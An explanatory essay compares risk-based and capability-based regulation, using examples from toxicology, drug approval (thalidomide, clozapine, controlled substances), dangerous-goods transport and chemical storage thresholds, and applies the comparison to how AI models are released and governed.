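# Risk-based and capability-based regulation: governing dangerous technologies by likely harm or by potential

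## What is the difference between a technology's potential and its risk?

Risk-based regulation and capability-based regulation are two ways of deciding how strictly to control a dangerous technology. Under risk-based rules, strictness depends on the harm people can expect from the technology as it is actually used. Under capability-based rules, it depends on what the technology could do, regardless of who uses it or how. Specialists in chemicals law call the second approach hazard-based. Most countries use both. They let pharmacies sell medicines that can kill in overdose, but they require laboratories to lock away certain pathogens because of what those pathogens could do. The choice has come up again for artificial intelligence (AI), where the same program may help one person repair software and another break into it.

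### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is a property of a thing that can cause harm, whether or not anyone comes near it. Exposure is the contact between the hazard and the people or systems it could harm, including how much, how often and by what route. Risk is the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, given the actual exposure. *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*, an explainer from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), gives the example of a tiger that could seriously injure a person wherever it lives, but a zoo enclosure keeps the risk low. BfR's assessors identify what a substance could do to health, describe those effects, estimate how much contact people have with it, and only then characterise the risk. Linseed and bitter apricot kernels release hydrogen cyanide when chewed, but BfR expects no harm to people who follow the consumption advice.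 The European Food Safety Authority's glossary entry *hazard* likewise ties risk to "specific conditions", such as how much of a contaminant a food contains and how often people eat it.

An invented example shows how far hazard and risk can come apart. Suppose a factory holds a gas so toxic that half the people who breathe it die. The gas sits in a sealed plant with 40 workers, and engineers put the chance of a leak that reaches them at 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose also that 20 million people keep a mildly toxic cleaning fluid under the kitchen sink. In any year 1 in 1,000 of them swallows enough to fall ill, and of those who fall ill 1 in 1,000 dies. The expected deaths per year are then:

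- Gas: 40 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 = 0.002
- Cleaning fluid: 20,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 20

The gas is 500 times as deadly to a person who takes in a harmful dose, but the cleaning fluid kills 10,000 times as many people. A regulator who went by hazard would ban or license the gas and pay little attention to the fluid. A regulator who went by risk would start with the fluid, and ask for childproof caps or a weaker mixture. The second regulator would also have to make sure that the plant stays sealed, because the risk from the gas is low only while the seal holds.

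If the same plant stood at the edge of a town, where a leak would reach 100,000 people, the expected toll would rise to 5 deaths a year, still below the cleaning fluid's 20. Almost every year would have no deaths, but on average once in ten thousand years a leak would kill 50,000 people. The ranking would also become sensitive to errors in the estimated chance of a leak. If the true chance is 1 in 2,500 instead of 1 in 10,000, the two substances have the same expected toll, and thirty years without a leak fits either figure about equally well. People who favour hazard-based rules tend to have cases like this in mind, where the worst outcome is enormous and the probability is close to a guess.

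Hazard comes in degrees. *The codification of hazard* (Doe, Boobis and colleagues, 2021) splits it into severity (how bad the effect is) and potency (how little of the substance it takes). The paper quotes European Union guidance on chemicals that cause cancer, which says the dose needed to produce tumours in animals varies by a factor of up to a billion. Yet the EU's categories for those chemicals grade the strength of the evidence and ignore the dose. Doe and colleagues, one of whom works for the pesticide maker Syngenta, blame much of the long quarrel over hazard and risk on such yes-or-no labels. As they point out, regulators on either side of that quarrel need to know both what a substance can do and how much of it is needed.

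### Three things that "regulating harm" can mean

A legislator who promises to regulate harm might mean any of three policies. The first is to regulate potential, for example by restricting a gas because of what it would do to anyone who breathed it. The second is to regulate expected harm, for example by estimating who will come into contact with a cleaning fluid and setting rules on caps, labels and concentrations to match. The third is to respond to harm that has already happened by making whoever caused it pay damages, recall the product or go to prison.

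Legal systems do a good deal of this last kind of work, and few people on either side want to abolish it. The debate is about whether rules that bind people before anyone gets hurt, as the other two policies do, should follow potential or expected harm. Regulating by expected harm doesn't require waiting for victims, although calls for governments to regulate "actual harms" can sound like a proposal to do so. A medicines regulator, for example, acts on expected harm when it requires trials before a drug goes on sale and anyone has been hurt.

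Acting on expected harm requires an estimate of it, and sometimes nobody has a good one. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Martin Ebers follows the economist Frank Knight in using "risk" for cases where people can assign probabilities and "uncertainty" for cases where they can't. Ebers, whose research was supported by the technology industry association CCIA Europe, thinks risk-based regulation is the right approach to AI, but he grants that it arguably works best on problems people can quantify.

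### Capability as a hazard

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn inputs, such as questions, into outputs, such as answers or working code. A capability is something a model can do if someone tries to get it to. A model that can plan a cyberattack has that capability even when nobody is running it, in roughly the way that a chemical is toxic even when nobody is exposed to it.

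Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw the same parallel in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, written after a workshop with 22 experts. They call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves". Whether a capability leads to injury also depends on a person with a motive, a target, and the target's defences. They therefore argue that a capability test can show that an ability exists but does not measure risk, because it gives neither the probability of harm nor its size. An AI system may make each step of an attack more likely to succeed, let one attacker strike more often, or enable beginners who could not have tried before. The amount of damage depends on which of these happens and against whom.

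Exposure is more complicated when someone misuses an AI model than it is with the cleaning fluid, where the person who comes into contact with the hazard is also the one who falls ill. An attacker must first get access to the model, and then whatever the attacker makes with it must reach a victim. Rules can target either step. A developer can turn away suspicious users, and a hospital can fix security flaws in its own computers.

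The comparison with toxicology has other limits. Toxicologists can give animals rising doses and plot the response, whereas AI developers have to draw out a model's abilities and may miss some. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Also, not every AI hazard is a capability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), notes that work on the most advanced AI concentrates on what models can do, although a badly specified goal is also a well-established hazard.

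The vocabulary is also unsettled. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define a hazard as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm, which is slightly different from a property of a thing. The comparison still holds, but readers told that a model "poses a risk" need to check whether the writer means an ability or a likelihood.

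Many of the capabilities that cause most concern are dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help an engineer fix them or a thief exploit them, and both may type the same request. Removing the ability from the model would remove the benefit along with the harm. Several companies faced a version of this problem in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, and that the companies released the models anyway with additional safeguards, which are measures such as refusals, filters and monitoring that make a dangerous capability harder to misuse. The companies were responding to a possible capability, but they made it harder to reach instead of withholding the models. Real policies often mix the two approaches in this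 way.

### Forms of release

Exposure depends largely on how a developer releases a model. Short of keeping it in-house, the most restrictive option is trusted access, which limits certain capabilities to vetted users. At the start of September 2026, the AI company Anthropic made its model Claude Fable 5.1 generally available but kept Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shared an underlying model, with conservative safeguards on the public version and fewer restrictions for the partners. Fable is a hosted model, which users reach through the developer's servers, using an app or their own code. The developer can therefore monitor,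 change or withdraw access. Some developers also let outside users train a hosted model further for their own purposes. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, give users much more control because anyone can download their weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Users can run and study such a model on their own machines and adapt it, for example to a neglected language, but they can also train its safeguards away. Websites that host the files can take them down, which hinders casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already made. A developer may also release a model in stages, to larger and larger groups, watching for trouble before each step.

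### "Risk-based" in European law

In the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on artificial intelligence, "risk-based" means that lawmakers sorted uses of AI into tiers in advance. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online text of the law, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is close to a toxicologist's definition. This causes a good deal of confusion, because a reader might expect officials to estimate both quantities for each product. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists tiers ranging from prohibited practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as deciding who gets credit, to spam filters, which face almost no rules. The tiers apply to AI systems, and general-purpose models have separate requirements.

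In this setting, "high-risk" is the name of a category of use, and a product can fall into it without anyone having calculated that its risk is high. Ebers objects that a tool that only detects duplicates in a dataset can be included because of the sector it serves, and its provider then has to document why it should be exempt. A fixed list does have the practical advantage that a company can check whether it is covered without estimating the probability of harm.

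### Proportionate to what?

Medicines and dangerous goods circulate under rules about who may have them, in what quantity and on what conditions. The same kind of exposure control might govern the release of AI models whose abilities can be used for both help and harm. The main alternative is the capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a model must receive stronger safeguards or may not be released. Such thresholds have the same problem that Doe and colleagues describe for chemicals, which is that any line drawn across a continuum causes difficulties for the cases close to it.

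Supporters of both approaches call their own proportionate. Under the EU's founding treaties, a proportionate measure is one that does not go beyond what its objectives require. *Recital 26*, in the European Commission's online text of the AI Act, presents the risk-based approach as the way to proportionate rules. For Ebers, that means matching burdens to the dangers of a particular application and also counting its benefits. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a company policy for increasingly powerful models, also calls for risk governance that is "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Such frameworks typically commit a developer to specified protections once its models reach a set threshold, which is also a form of proportionality because the protections grow with the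 models' abilities.

The two sides disagree about whether rules should be proportionate to a technology's likely harm or to its potential. The risk-based case is that restricting a capability sacrifices its benefits and prevents little harm if would-be attackers cannot get at it or could do little damage with it. The sealed plant with its 40 workers fits this case well. The capability-based case is more like the plant beside the town, where the size of the possible disaster is easier to establish than its probability. The form of release matters to both sides because it determines what a developer can do if an estimate turns out to be wrong. The developer can still tighten access to a model it hosts, but not to one whose weights it has published.

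## How can a medicine known to be dangerous be lawfully sold?

Medicines law allows the sale of drugs that can cause harm. *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, states that every drug can have adverse effects. A company therefore demonstrates safety by showing that the benefits outweigh the risks when people use the drug as its label describes. *From laboratory to patients* (2025), a European Medicines Agency guide, applies the same test and adds that a serious side effect may be acceptable in a cancer drug but not in a painkiller. Whether a hazard is acceptable depends on who takes the drug and how they benefit.

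### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A developer first tests the drug in the laboratory for organ damage, harm to a developing baby and signs that long-term use could cause cancer. In phase 1 of the human trials, usually 20 to 100 healthy volunteers take the drug so that researchers can see how the body reacts and find a safe dose. In phase 2, researchers give it to a few hundred patients who have the disease, to learn whether it works and how much they need. Phase 3 tests the benefit and side effects more firmly in hundreds to thousands of patients. Researchers expose more people only if the results so far justify it, so an unexpected harm in phase 1 injures a small number of people instead of thousands. EMA estimates that all this takes about 8 to 15 years, and the official evaluation takes about one more.

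The regulator then approves the drug for a stated use or rejects it. FDA's reviewers consider how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how good the evidence is and what could limit the risk. A drug that does more harm than good in patients generally may still help a subgroup, or be acceptable at a lower dose, and the label can restrict it to that group or dose. But FDA makes this judgement for a whole population of patients, so it may reject a drug that some of them would willingly take despite the risk.

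Approval comes with conditions that limit who is exposed to the drug. The label lists people who must not take it and any tests that others need first. Pharmacists can dispense many drugs only with a doctor's prescription. For a few especially dangerous drugs, regulators also restrict distribution to doctors, pharmacies and patients enrolled in a safety programme.

Some dangers still get through, for a reason that is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a side effect strikes 1 patient in 10,000. The chance that a trial with n participants includes at least one case is:

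1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

A trial needs about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 in 10,000, according to the EMA. Yet The Hospitalist reported that most pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. A trial of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including even one case, and a single case could easily be mistaken for coincidence. If a million people later take the drug, about 100 of them will suffer the side effect.

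Regulators keep collecting evidence after a drug goes on sale. In the EU, patients, doctors and companies report suspected side effects, and the European Medicines Agency screens a database of tens of millions of these reports for unusual patterns. A safety committee meets every month, and the authorities can add a warning, narrow the approved use or suspend the drug.

### Thalidomide

Much of this system exists because of thalidomide, which is now on sale again under the system's rules. The German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced the drug as a sedative in the late 1950s, and doctors were soon giving it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies marketed it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, estimates that more than 10,000 children had severe birth defects. Many had shortened or missing arms and legs,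 and many had damage to the heart, kidneys, eyes or ears. As many as 40% of babies with severe damage died in infancy. Nobody knows how many pregnancies ended in miscarriage.

Routine tests on rodents had found thalidomide non-toxic, according to *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy*. The drug was hazardous to embryos, but only from about day 20 to day 36 after fertilisation. Mice, the usual test animals, are also less sensitive to it than rabbits and monkeys. In 1961 two doctors, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia, independently identified the drug as the cause, and by 1962 companies had withdrawn it from most of the world.

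Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at FDA, reviewed the application to sell thalidomide in the United States. Under the law of 1938, a company could start selling a drug if the agency failed to act within 60 days. Kelsey asked for better evidence, including data on safety in pregnancy, and refused approval. But the manufacturer had already given the drug to 1,200 doctors without FDA's knowledge, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* estimates that 20,000 patients took it in what amounted to an unregulated trial. FDA links the drug to deformities in 17 babies born in the United States.

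Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun by investigating drug prices and advertising, and public anger over thalidomide helped pass a much stronger bill. Companies could no longer treat FDA's silence as permission to sell a new drug and had to wait for its approval. They also had to prove in well-controlled studies that the drug worked, obtain informed consent from the participants, and report serious side effects after sale. The requirement to prove effectiveness is the best-known part of the law, but it would probably not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The rules on approval and trials addressed what had gone wrong more directly.

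In 1965 a doctor named Sheskin reported that thalidomide relieved erythema nodosum leprosum, an inflammatory complication of leprosy. In trials, skin lesions improved in 70–80% of patients on thalidomide, against about 25% of those on placebo. FDA (1998) cited those results when it approved the drug for this use on 16 July 1998.

The approval came with a programme called S.T.E.P.S., run by the manufacturer, Celgene. Only registered doctors could prescribe the drug, and patients had to register too, use contraception and answer surveys. A woman who could become pregnant needed a negative pregnancy test within 24 hours of starting treatment, then tests every week for the first month and at least monthly after that. She also had to use two forms of contraception at once. Each prescription covered one month. Celgene limited the programme to 500 doctors and 500 pharmacies for the first three months,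 according to Pink Sheet's *Celgene Thalomid Initial Availability Will Be Limited to 500 Physicians*. Zeldis, Williams and colleagues (1999) suggested that the programme could be a model for other drugs with compelling benefits and profound risks.

This was the same molecule that had injured the children. FDA's label, *THALOMID (thalidomide) capsules, for oral use*, still warns that a single capsule taken during pregnancy can cause severe birth defects. The controls changed only who could get the drug and on what terms.

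The programme's own records suggest that its controls worked. *Thalidomide use in the US* (2006) reviewed about 124,000 patients who registered between September 1998 and the end of 2004, of whom about 6,000 were women who could become pregnant. Seventy-two of these women had a positive pregnancy test, but 69 of the results were false positives. Of the other three women, two had conceived before they received any thalidomide, and one was pregnant while taking it and miscarried. The review could count only the pregnancies the programme knew about, and the total was also low because 95% of the patients could not become pregnant. Even so, one known pregnancy during treatment among about 6,000 women is a good result for a drug with this history.

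Thalidomide continued to injure children in Brazil, which approved it for a complication of leprosy in 1965 but did not write detailed rules for its control until the 1990s. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* (Machado de Jesus, Santana and Leite, 2020) cites one count of 33 Brazilian cases between 1969 and 1995, and patients' groups found more. In 2006 a 17-year-old who had taken tablets prescribed to her mother gave birth to twins with malformations, one of whom died.

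Brazil's 2011 rules are much like the American ones. They require registered doctors, accredited dispensaries, a signed form, contraception, pregnancy tests and no more than 30 days' supply. But when officials mapped the dispensing centres between 2014 and 2016, they found some without accreditation, and the health ministry had not built the patient register that the rules require. The authorities received five more reports of women taking the drug in pregnancy between 2015 and 2018. The comparison with the United States is imperfect because most Brazilian tablets go to people with leprosy, while most American patients had cancer and were probably older. Still, restricting who may have a drug does little if family members share tablets and nobody has a list of patients.

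### Do restrictions on distribution work?

Thalidomide in the United States may be the best argument for restricted distribution. In 2007 Congress gave FDA the power to require such controls from manufacturers, called risk evaluation and mitigation strategies (REMS). *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* reports that 63 drugs or drug classes had a REMS by May 2023, and that 59 of these required more than leaflets and letters, such as registers or blood tests. It calls the evidence on their effectiveness mixed. *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* recounts that government auditors questioned in 2013 whether FDA had enough data to tell if the system was meeting its goals.

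The acne drug isotretinoin, which also causes birth defects, has been a harder case. *Ethical challenges of pregnancy prevention programs* (2008) reported that women taking it continued to become pregnant during the first full year of its American programme. The EU revised its rules for isotretinoin and related drugs in 2018. *Impact of the 2018 revised Pregnancy Prevention Programme* examined health records from Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain and found little effect on prescribing or on precautions against pregnancy. Acne patients are often young women, so a programme for them has many more chances to fail than one for cancer patients.

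Restrictions can also keep a good drug from people who need it. Clozapine is generally considered the most effective antipsychotic for schizophrenia, and it reduces the risk of suicide more than other antipsychotics, according to The Medical Letter (2025). But it can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. Until 2025, American doctors had to report a patient's blood count before a pharmacy could dispense the drug. The FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 in November 2024 to abolish the reporting programme, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025). The agency formally removed it on 13 June 2025.

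FDA (2025) explained the decision by looking at what had changed since it first approved clozapine in 1989. Its staff asked whether the danger was different, whether doctors now understood it better, and whether they were checking blood counts. With outside researchers, they drew on 20 years of data from several kinds of health care system. The danger remained, and although it is greatest in the first 18 weeks, it never falls to zero. But doctors knew far more about it than they had in 1989, and patients and carers told the advisers that the programme sometimes hindered treatment. The label keeps its boxed warning, the most prominent kind, and FDA still recommends the blood tests, but a pharmacist no longer has to verify the result. It is too early to know whether FDA was right, because that depends on how many more patients get clozapine and how many of them die of infections. Cases of neutropenia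 will probably be harder to count now that reporting is no longer compulsory.

### Potential for abuse

Regulators do judge a medicine by its potential when it is likely to attract people who have no medical need for it. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, US officials sort such drugs into five schedules by their potential for abuse, whether they have an accepted medical use, and how dependent users become. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Doctors cannot prescribe them, and researchers need special permission to study them. Schedule II drugs also have a high potential for abuse, but they have an accepted medical use, so doctors may prescribe them under strict rules.

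Heroin is in Schedule I, while fentanyl, a far more potent opioid, is in Schedule II because surgeons and cancer patients need it. A ranking by hazard alone would put fentanyl in the stricter category. British doctors may prescribe heroin for severe pain under the name diamorphine, so "accepted medical use" depends on a country's medical practice as well as on the drug itself. "Potential for abuse" also depends partly on how people behave, since the Act tells officials to consider a drug's history and current pattern of abuse.

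Schedule I is nevertheless close to capability-based regulation, because it bars careful users as well as reckless ones. A drug can also be hard to remove from the schedule, because the listing obstructs research that might show it has a medical use.

For controlled drugs that do reach the market, FDA's benefit-risk assessment also covers misuse and accidental exposure, both by patients and by others who might get hold of the drug. An opioid that works well for the patient may still be judged too risky if enough of it ends up with that patient's teenage children. FDA therefore has to predict how people will act against its instructions, which is much harder than predicting how a body will respond to a dose.

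### What turns up after approval

Nicholas Downing and colleagues measured how often safety problems emerge after approval. They took all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* (2017) reported that they found 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 public safety communications, affecting 32% of the products. The median time from approval to the first of these events was 4.2 years.

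Safety concerns drove only 3 of the 222 products off the market. In most of the other cases where FDA acted, it decided that patients could keep taking the drug if they and their doctors knew more about it. The study counted official actions, not injured patients, so it doesn't show how much harm came before the warnings. A low count could also mean that a regulator failed to issue warnings.

Medicines that received accelerated approval, or that the FDA approved close to its deadline, had more safety problems later, while those it reviewed in under 200 days had fewer, according to Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*. The quick reviews may have been of easy cases, and some of the decisions near the deadline may have been rushed.

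Accelerated approval lets a drug for a serious disease onto the market on early signs of benefit, with further studies to follow. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* looked at 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69%), after a median of 2.2 years, and two left the market for safety reasons. The 69% isn't comparable with Downing's 32% because it includes less serious additions to the label. For someone with an untreatable cancer, taking a drug with unknown side effects may be much better than waiting for the full evidence.

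### The cost of waiting

Databases of side effects do not record patients who die while a useful drug is still under review. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half and cost consumers more than it saved them. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) studied the American laws that, from 1992 onwards, sped up reviews by charging companies fees and setting deadlines for FDA. They estimated that the faster access was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 years were lost to drugs that FDA approved and later withdrew. The larger figure is less certain because it comes from converting estimated economic gains into years of life, not from counting patients.

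Suppose a drug would save 2,000 lives a year among a million patients but has an unknown side effect that kills 1 in 10,000 of them, or 100 a year. A trial of 30,000 people would probably include at least one such death, but if the trial delayed the drug by a year, 2,000 people would die whom the drug could have saved. If FDA approved the drug at once and took four years to discover the side effect, 400 people would die of it. Approving the drug at once is better here, provided that surveillance finds the problem. For thalidomide in 1960, waiting was the better choice, because a new sedative for morning sickness saved few lives, if any, and the damage was enormous.

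### What the system relies on

The results of medicines law depend on some practical conditions, which matter to anyone who proposes drug-style approval for AI models. One is a measurable dose, which researchers can raise in steps, observing the effects, to set a limit to print on the packet. Thalidomide is an exception because one capsule is enough to injure an embryo, so the controls had to restrict who took it.

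Comparing benefits and risks also requires a stated use, but American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other purposes. FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, but from mid-2001 to the end of 2004 more than 88% of its use in the United States was for cancer, a use that FDA did not approve until 2006. The restrictions on distribution applied to the cancer patients too.

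Those restrictions depend on a supply chain with a limited number of manufacturers and pharmacies that officials can inspect. Brazil's trouble with thalidomide began where that chain was poorly controlled. Fentanyl is a more extreme case, because most of the fentanyl that kills Americans comes from illegal producers, whom pharmacy rules cannot control.

Finally, the authorities must be able to recall a drug. In 1962 the FDA campaigned nationwide to recover the thalidomide that American doctors had received, and President Kennedy warned people to check their medicine cabinets. The recall was late and clumsy, but nobody could take the tablets that inspectors collected, and the families who handed them in could not make more.

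## How do the rules for dangerous goods control exposure?

Petrol, acid, fertiliser and batteries travel by road, rail, sea and air. Governments assume that people need these goods and concentrate on preventing accidents in transit. They don't weigh the benefits of each shipment as FDA weighs those of a drug. A United Nations (UN) committee of experts published the first version of a common scheme in 1956. The UN's *Recommendations on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2019) give the scheme's aim as making transport feasible, and would exclude only goods "too dangerous to be accepted for transport".

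The recommendations are not directly binding but, as BfR explains, governments can copy their main part, the Model Regulations, into national law. The committee revises them regularly. In December 2024 it adopted provisions for batteries that contain both lithium-ion and sodium-ion cells, according to the United Nations (2025).

### From the test to the lorry

Before a substance can be transported, it must be classified by what it could do, using tests described in a UN manual. The company sending the goods, called the consignor, usually classifies them, though a government authority must do so for some goods. There are nine classes, which are not numbered in order of danger: explosives (1), gases (2), flammable liquids (3), flammable solids and substances that ignite by themselves or react dangerously with water (4), oxidising substances (5), toxic and infectious substances (6), radioactive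 material (7), corrosive substances (8) and miscellaneous dangers (9).

Most substances also get a packing group, which is I for high danger, II for medium and III for low. Explosives, gases and radioactive material have their own grading systems. Doe and colleagues complained that the EU's cancer categories ignore how much of a chemical it takes to do harm. Packing groups avoid that problem because they grade how severe the hazard is.

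The classification leads to an entry in the Dangerous Goods List. Acetone, the solvent in nail-varnish remover, is number 1090, and perfume is number 1266. Each entry gives the substance's class, packing group and conditions for transport, such as which containers and tanks may hold it. Labels warn everyone who handles the package, and their colours help loaders keep incompatible goods apart. Each form of transport adds its own limits, so a package that is acceptable on a lorry may be too large for a cargo aircraft and forbidden on a passenger aircraft. European authorities also restrict routes by closing some road tunnels to certain loads.

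For explosives, the hazard is harder to separate from the conditions of transport. An article may be classed as a minor hazard because its package would contain the effects of an accident, and a new package design can require a new classification. A few explosive substances are so sensitive that the Model Regulations prohibit their transport.

### Small quantities and unknown substances

Someone who sends a bottle of acetone nail-varnish remover does not need the same paperwork as a tanker driver. Acetone burns just as readily in either container, but a leaking bottle endangers far fewer people. The list sets a "limited quantity" for many substances, which for acetone is one litre per inner container. Below that limit, the consignor can replace the usual hazard labels with a simpler mark. In December 2006 the United Nations committee added provisions for even smaller "excepted quantities".

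The Model Regulations also let consignors send samples whose hazards are not yet known, because a laboratory cannot test a sample it cannot receive. The consignor assigns a provisional class and applies the most severe packing group possible for that class. Each package may hold at most 2.5 kg and no other goods. This permission excludes samples that the consignor thinks are infectious, radioactive or explosive, although certain reactive substances have a separate procedure. The rules therefore allow substances of uncertain hazard to travel in small quantities under strict conditions, but only where the worst plausible outcome is tolerable.

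### Lithium batteries by air

Lithium-ion batteries, the rechargeable kind in phones and laptops, belong to Class 9. Each design must normally pass UN tests that imitate the stresses of transport, such as vibration and changes of altitude. The limits then depend on how the battery travels. The *Battery Guidance Document* (2025) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, gives the following maximum weights of batteries per package of cargo. A watt-hour (Wh) is a unit of stored energy, and most consumer batteries hold less than 100 Wh.

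| Lithium-ion batteries sent as cargo | Passenger aircraft | Cargo aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, over 100 Wh | Forbidden | 35 kg |
| Alone, 100 Wh or less | Forbidden | 10 kg |
| With or inside equipment, over 100 Wh | 5 kg | 35 kg |
| With or inside equipment, 100 Wh or less | 5 kg | 5 kg |

Batteries sent alone must also be charged to no more than 30% of their capacity. National authorities can approve exceptions to this limit and to the ban on carrying these batteries on passenger aircraft.

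PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2019), a rule from the US agency for the transport of hazardous materials, gives the reasons for these limits. A damaged, overcharged or badly made cell can heat itself until it releases flammable gas and makes neighbouring cells overheat. In fire tests by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), igniting the gas from about six fully charged cells raised the pressure by 1.2 pounds per square inch, while an aircraft's cargo compartment is designed to withstand only about 1. It took 20 half-charged cells to produce the same pressure. Half-charged cells could still spread a fire, and in a 2010 test of 100 of them, all overheated. Regulators eventually chose a lower limit of 30% charge.

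Fires destroyed three aircraft in 2007, 2010 and 2011 and killed four people, and investigators suspected that batteries in the cargo had started the fires or made them worse. PHMSA also found 13 incidents of smoke, fire, extreme heat or explosion between 2010 and 2016 that its rule would have affected. Factories made more than seven billion lithium-ion cells in 2017, so a fire on any particular flight was very unlikely. PHMSA accepted this but still judged the risk unacceptable, because an aircraft's fire suppression system could not cope with such a fire. People who favour hazard-based rules reason in much the same way about rare disasters. But PHMSA still allowed batteries to be flown, with restrictions. It banned them from one kind of aircraft when shipped on their own and limited their charge on another.

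The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, had already adopted the passenger-aircraft ban in February 2016. ICAO (2016) described it as an interim measure until a new packaging standard, expected by 2018, was ready. The ban was still in IATA's guidance in 2025. According to Lowy's *UN panel agrees to ban battery shipments on airliners* (2016), ICAO's decision was not binding, but most countries follow its standards. AINonline's *ICAO Bans Lithium-ion Battery Shipments by Passenger Airlines* (2016) reported continuing industry concern that the ban did not cover cargo airlines. The concern was reasonable, since all four people killed in the earlier accidents were crew on cargo aircraft. Cargo aircraft carry far fewer people, which lowers the expected deaths from a fire but does not make the pilots safer.

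Under the earlier American rules, the relief for small quantities also covered large shipments made up of small packages. A package with no more than eight small cells or two small batteries could travel with simpler markings and without the airline's usual acceptance checks, and the rules did not limit how many such packages could travel together. Consignors could therefore stack large numbers of them on one pallet without a standard declaration to the airline or the pilot, even though the size of a fire depended on the whole pile. PHMSA cut the relief to one package per consignment. It estimated that the whole rule would cost $46.6 million over ten years, with $44.3 million of that coming from this change. PHMSA listed the safety benefits but did not quantify them, so its estimate cannot show whether the change was worth the money.

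Regulators have since tightened the conditions without changing the battery's class. From 1 January 2026, the 30% limit also applies to most lithium-ion batteries packed alongside equipment (DHL, *Lithium Battery Shipping Rules*). For batteries installed inside equipment, such as a phone in its box, the limit is still only a recommendation.

ICAO's 2016 ban did not cover devices that passengers carry themselves. Cabin crew can see and reach a smoking laptop, but not a pallet in the hold. But passengers bring many batteries. Frommer's *Airline Restrictions on Lithium Batteries Are Tightening in 2027* (2026) reported in August that the FAA had logged 58 incidents of smoke, fire or extreme heat on commercial aircraft so far that year. From January 2027, nearly all airlines will limit passengers to two power banks each and ban them from using or recharging these on board.

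### Storage rules that depend on tonnage

Goods also spend time in warehouses, where stocks can grow far larger than any lorry load. The EU's main law on such stocks is *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III after the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. It lists dangerous substances and sets two threshold tonnages for each. A site that reaches the lower threshold is a lower-tier establishment, and its operator must notify the authorities and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents. A site that reaches the higher threshold is upper-tier, and its operator must also produce a safety report and an emergency plan.

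Ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser that can also explode, has four pairs of thresholds, depending on its grade. The strictest pair covers off-specification material, such as product that a factory has rejected:

| Grade of ammonium nitrate | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Off-specification material | 10 | 50 |
| Technical grade | 350 | 2,500 |
| Fertiliser grade | 1,250 | 5,000 |
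| Certain compound fertilisers | 5,000 | 10,000 |

A merchant with 300 tonnes of the technical grade falls below both tiers, one with 1,000 tonnes is in the lower tier, and one with 3,000 tonnes is in the upper tier. The substance is identical at all three sites, but a larger stock can do more damage. Operators cannot avoid the rules by keeping several substances just under their limits. If no single substance reaches its threshold, the operator divides each quantity by the threshold for that substance and adds up the results for substances with the same kind of hazard:

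q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the quantity of a substance on the site and Q is its threshold. A site with 60% of the upper-tier threshold for one flammable substance and 50% for another has a total of 1.1, so it belongs in the upper tier.

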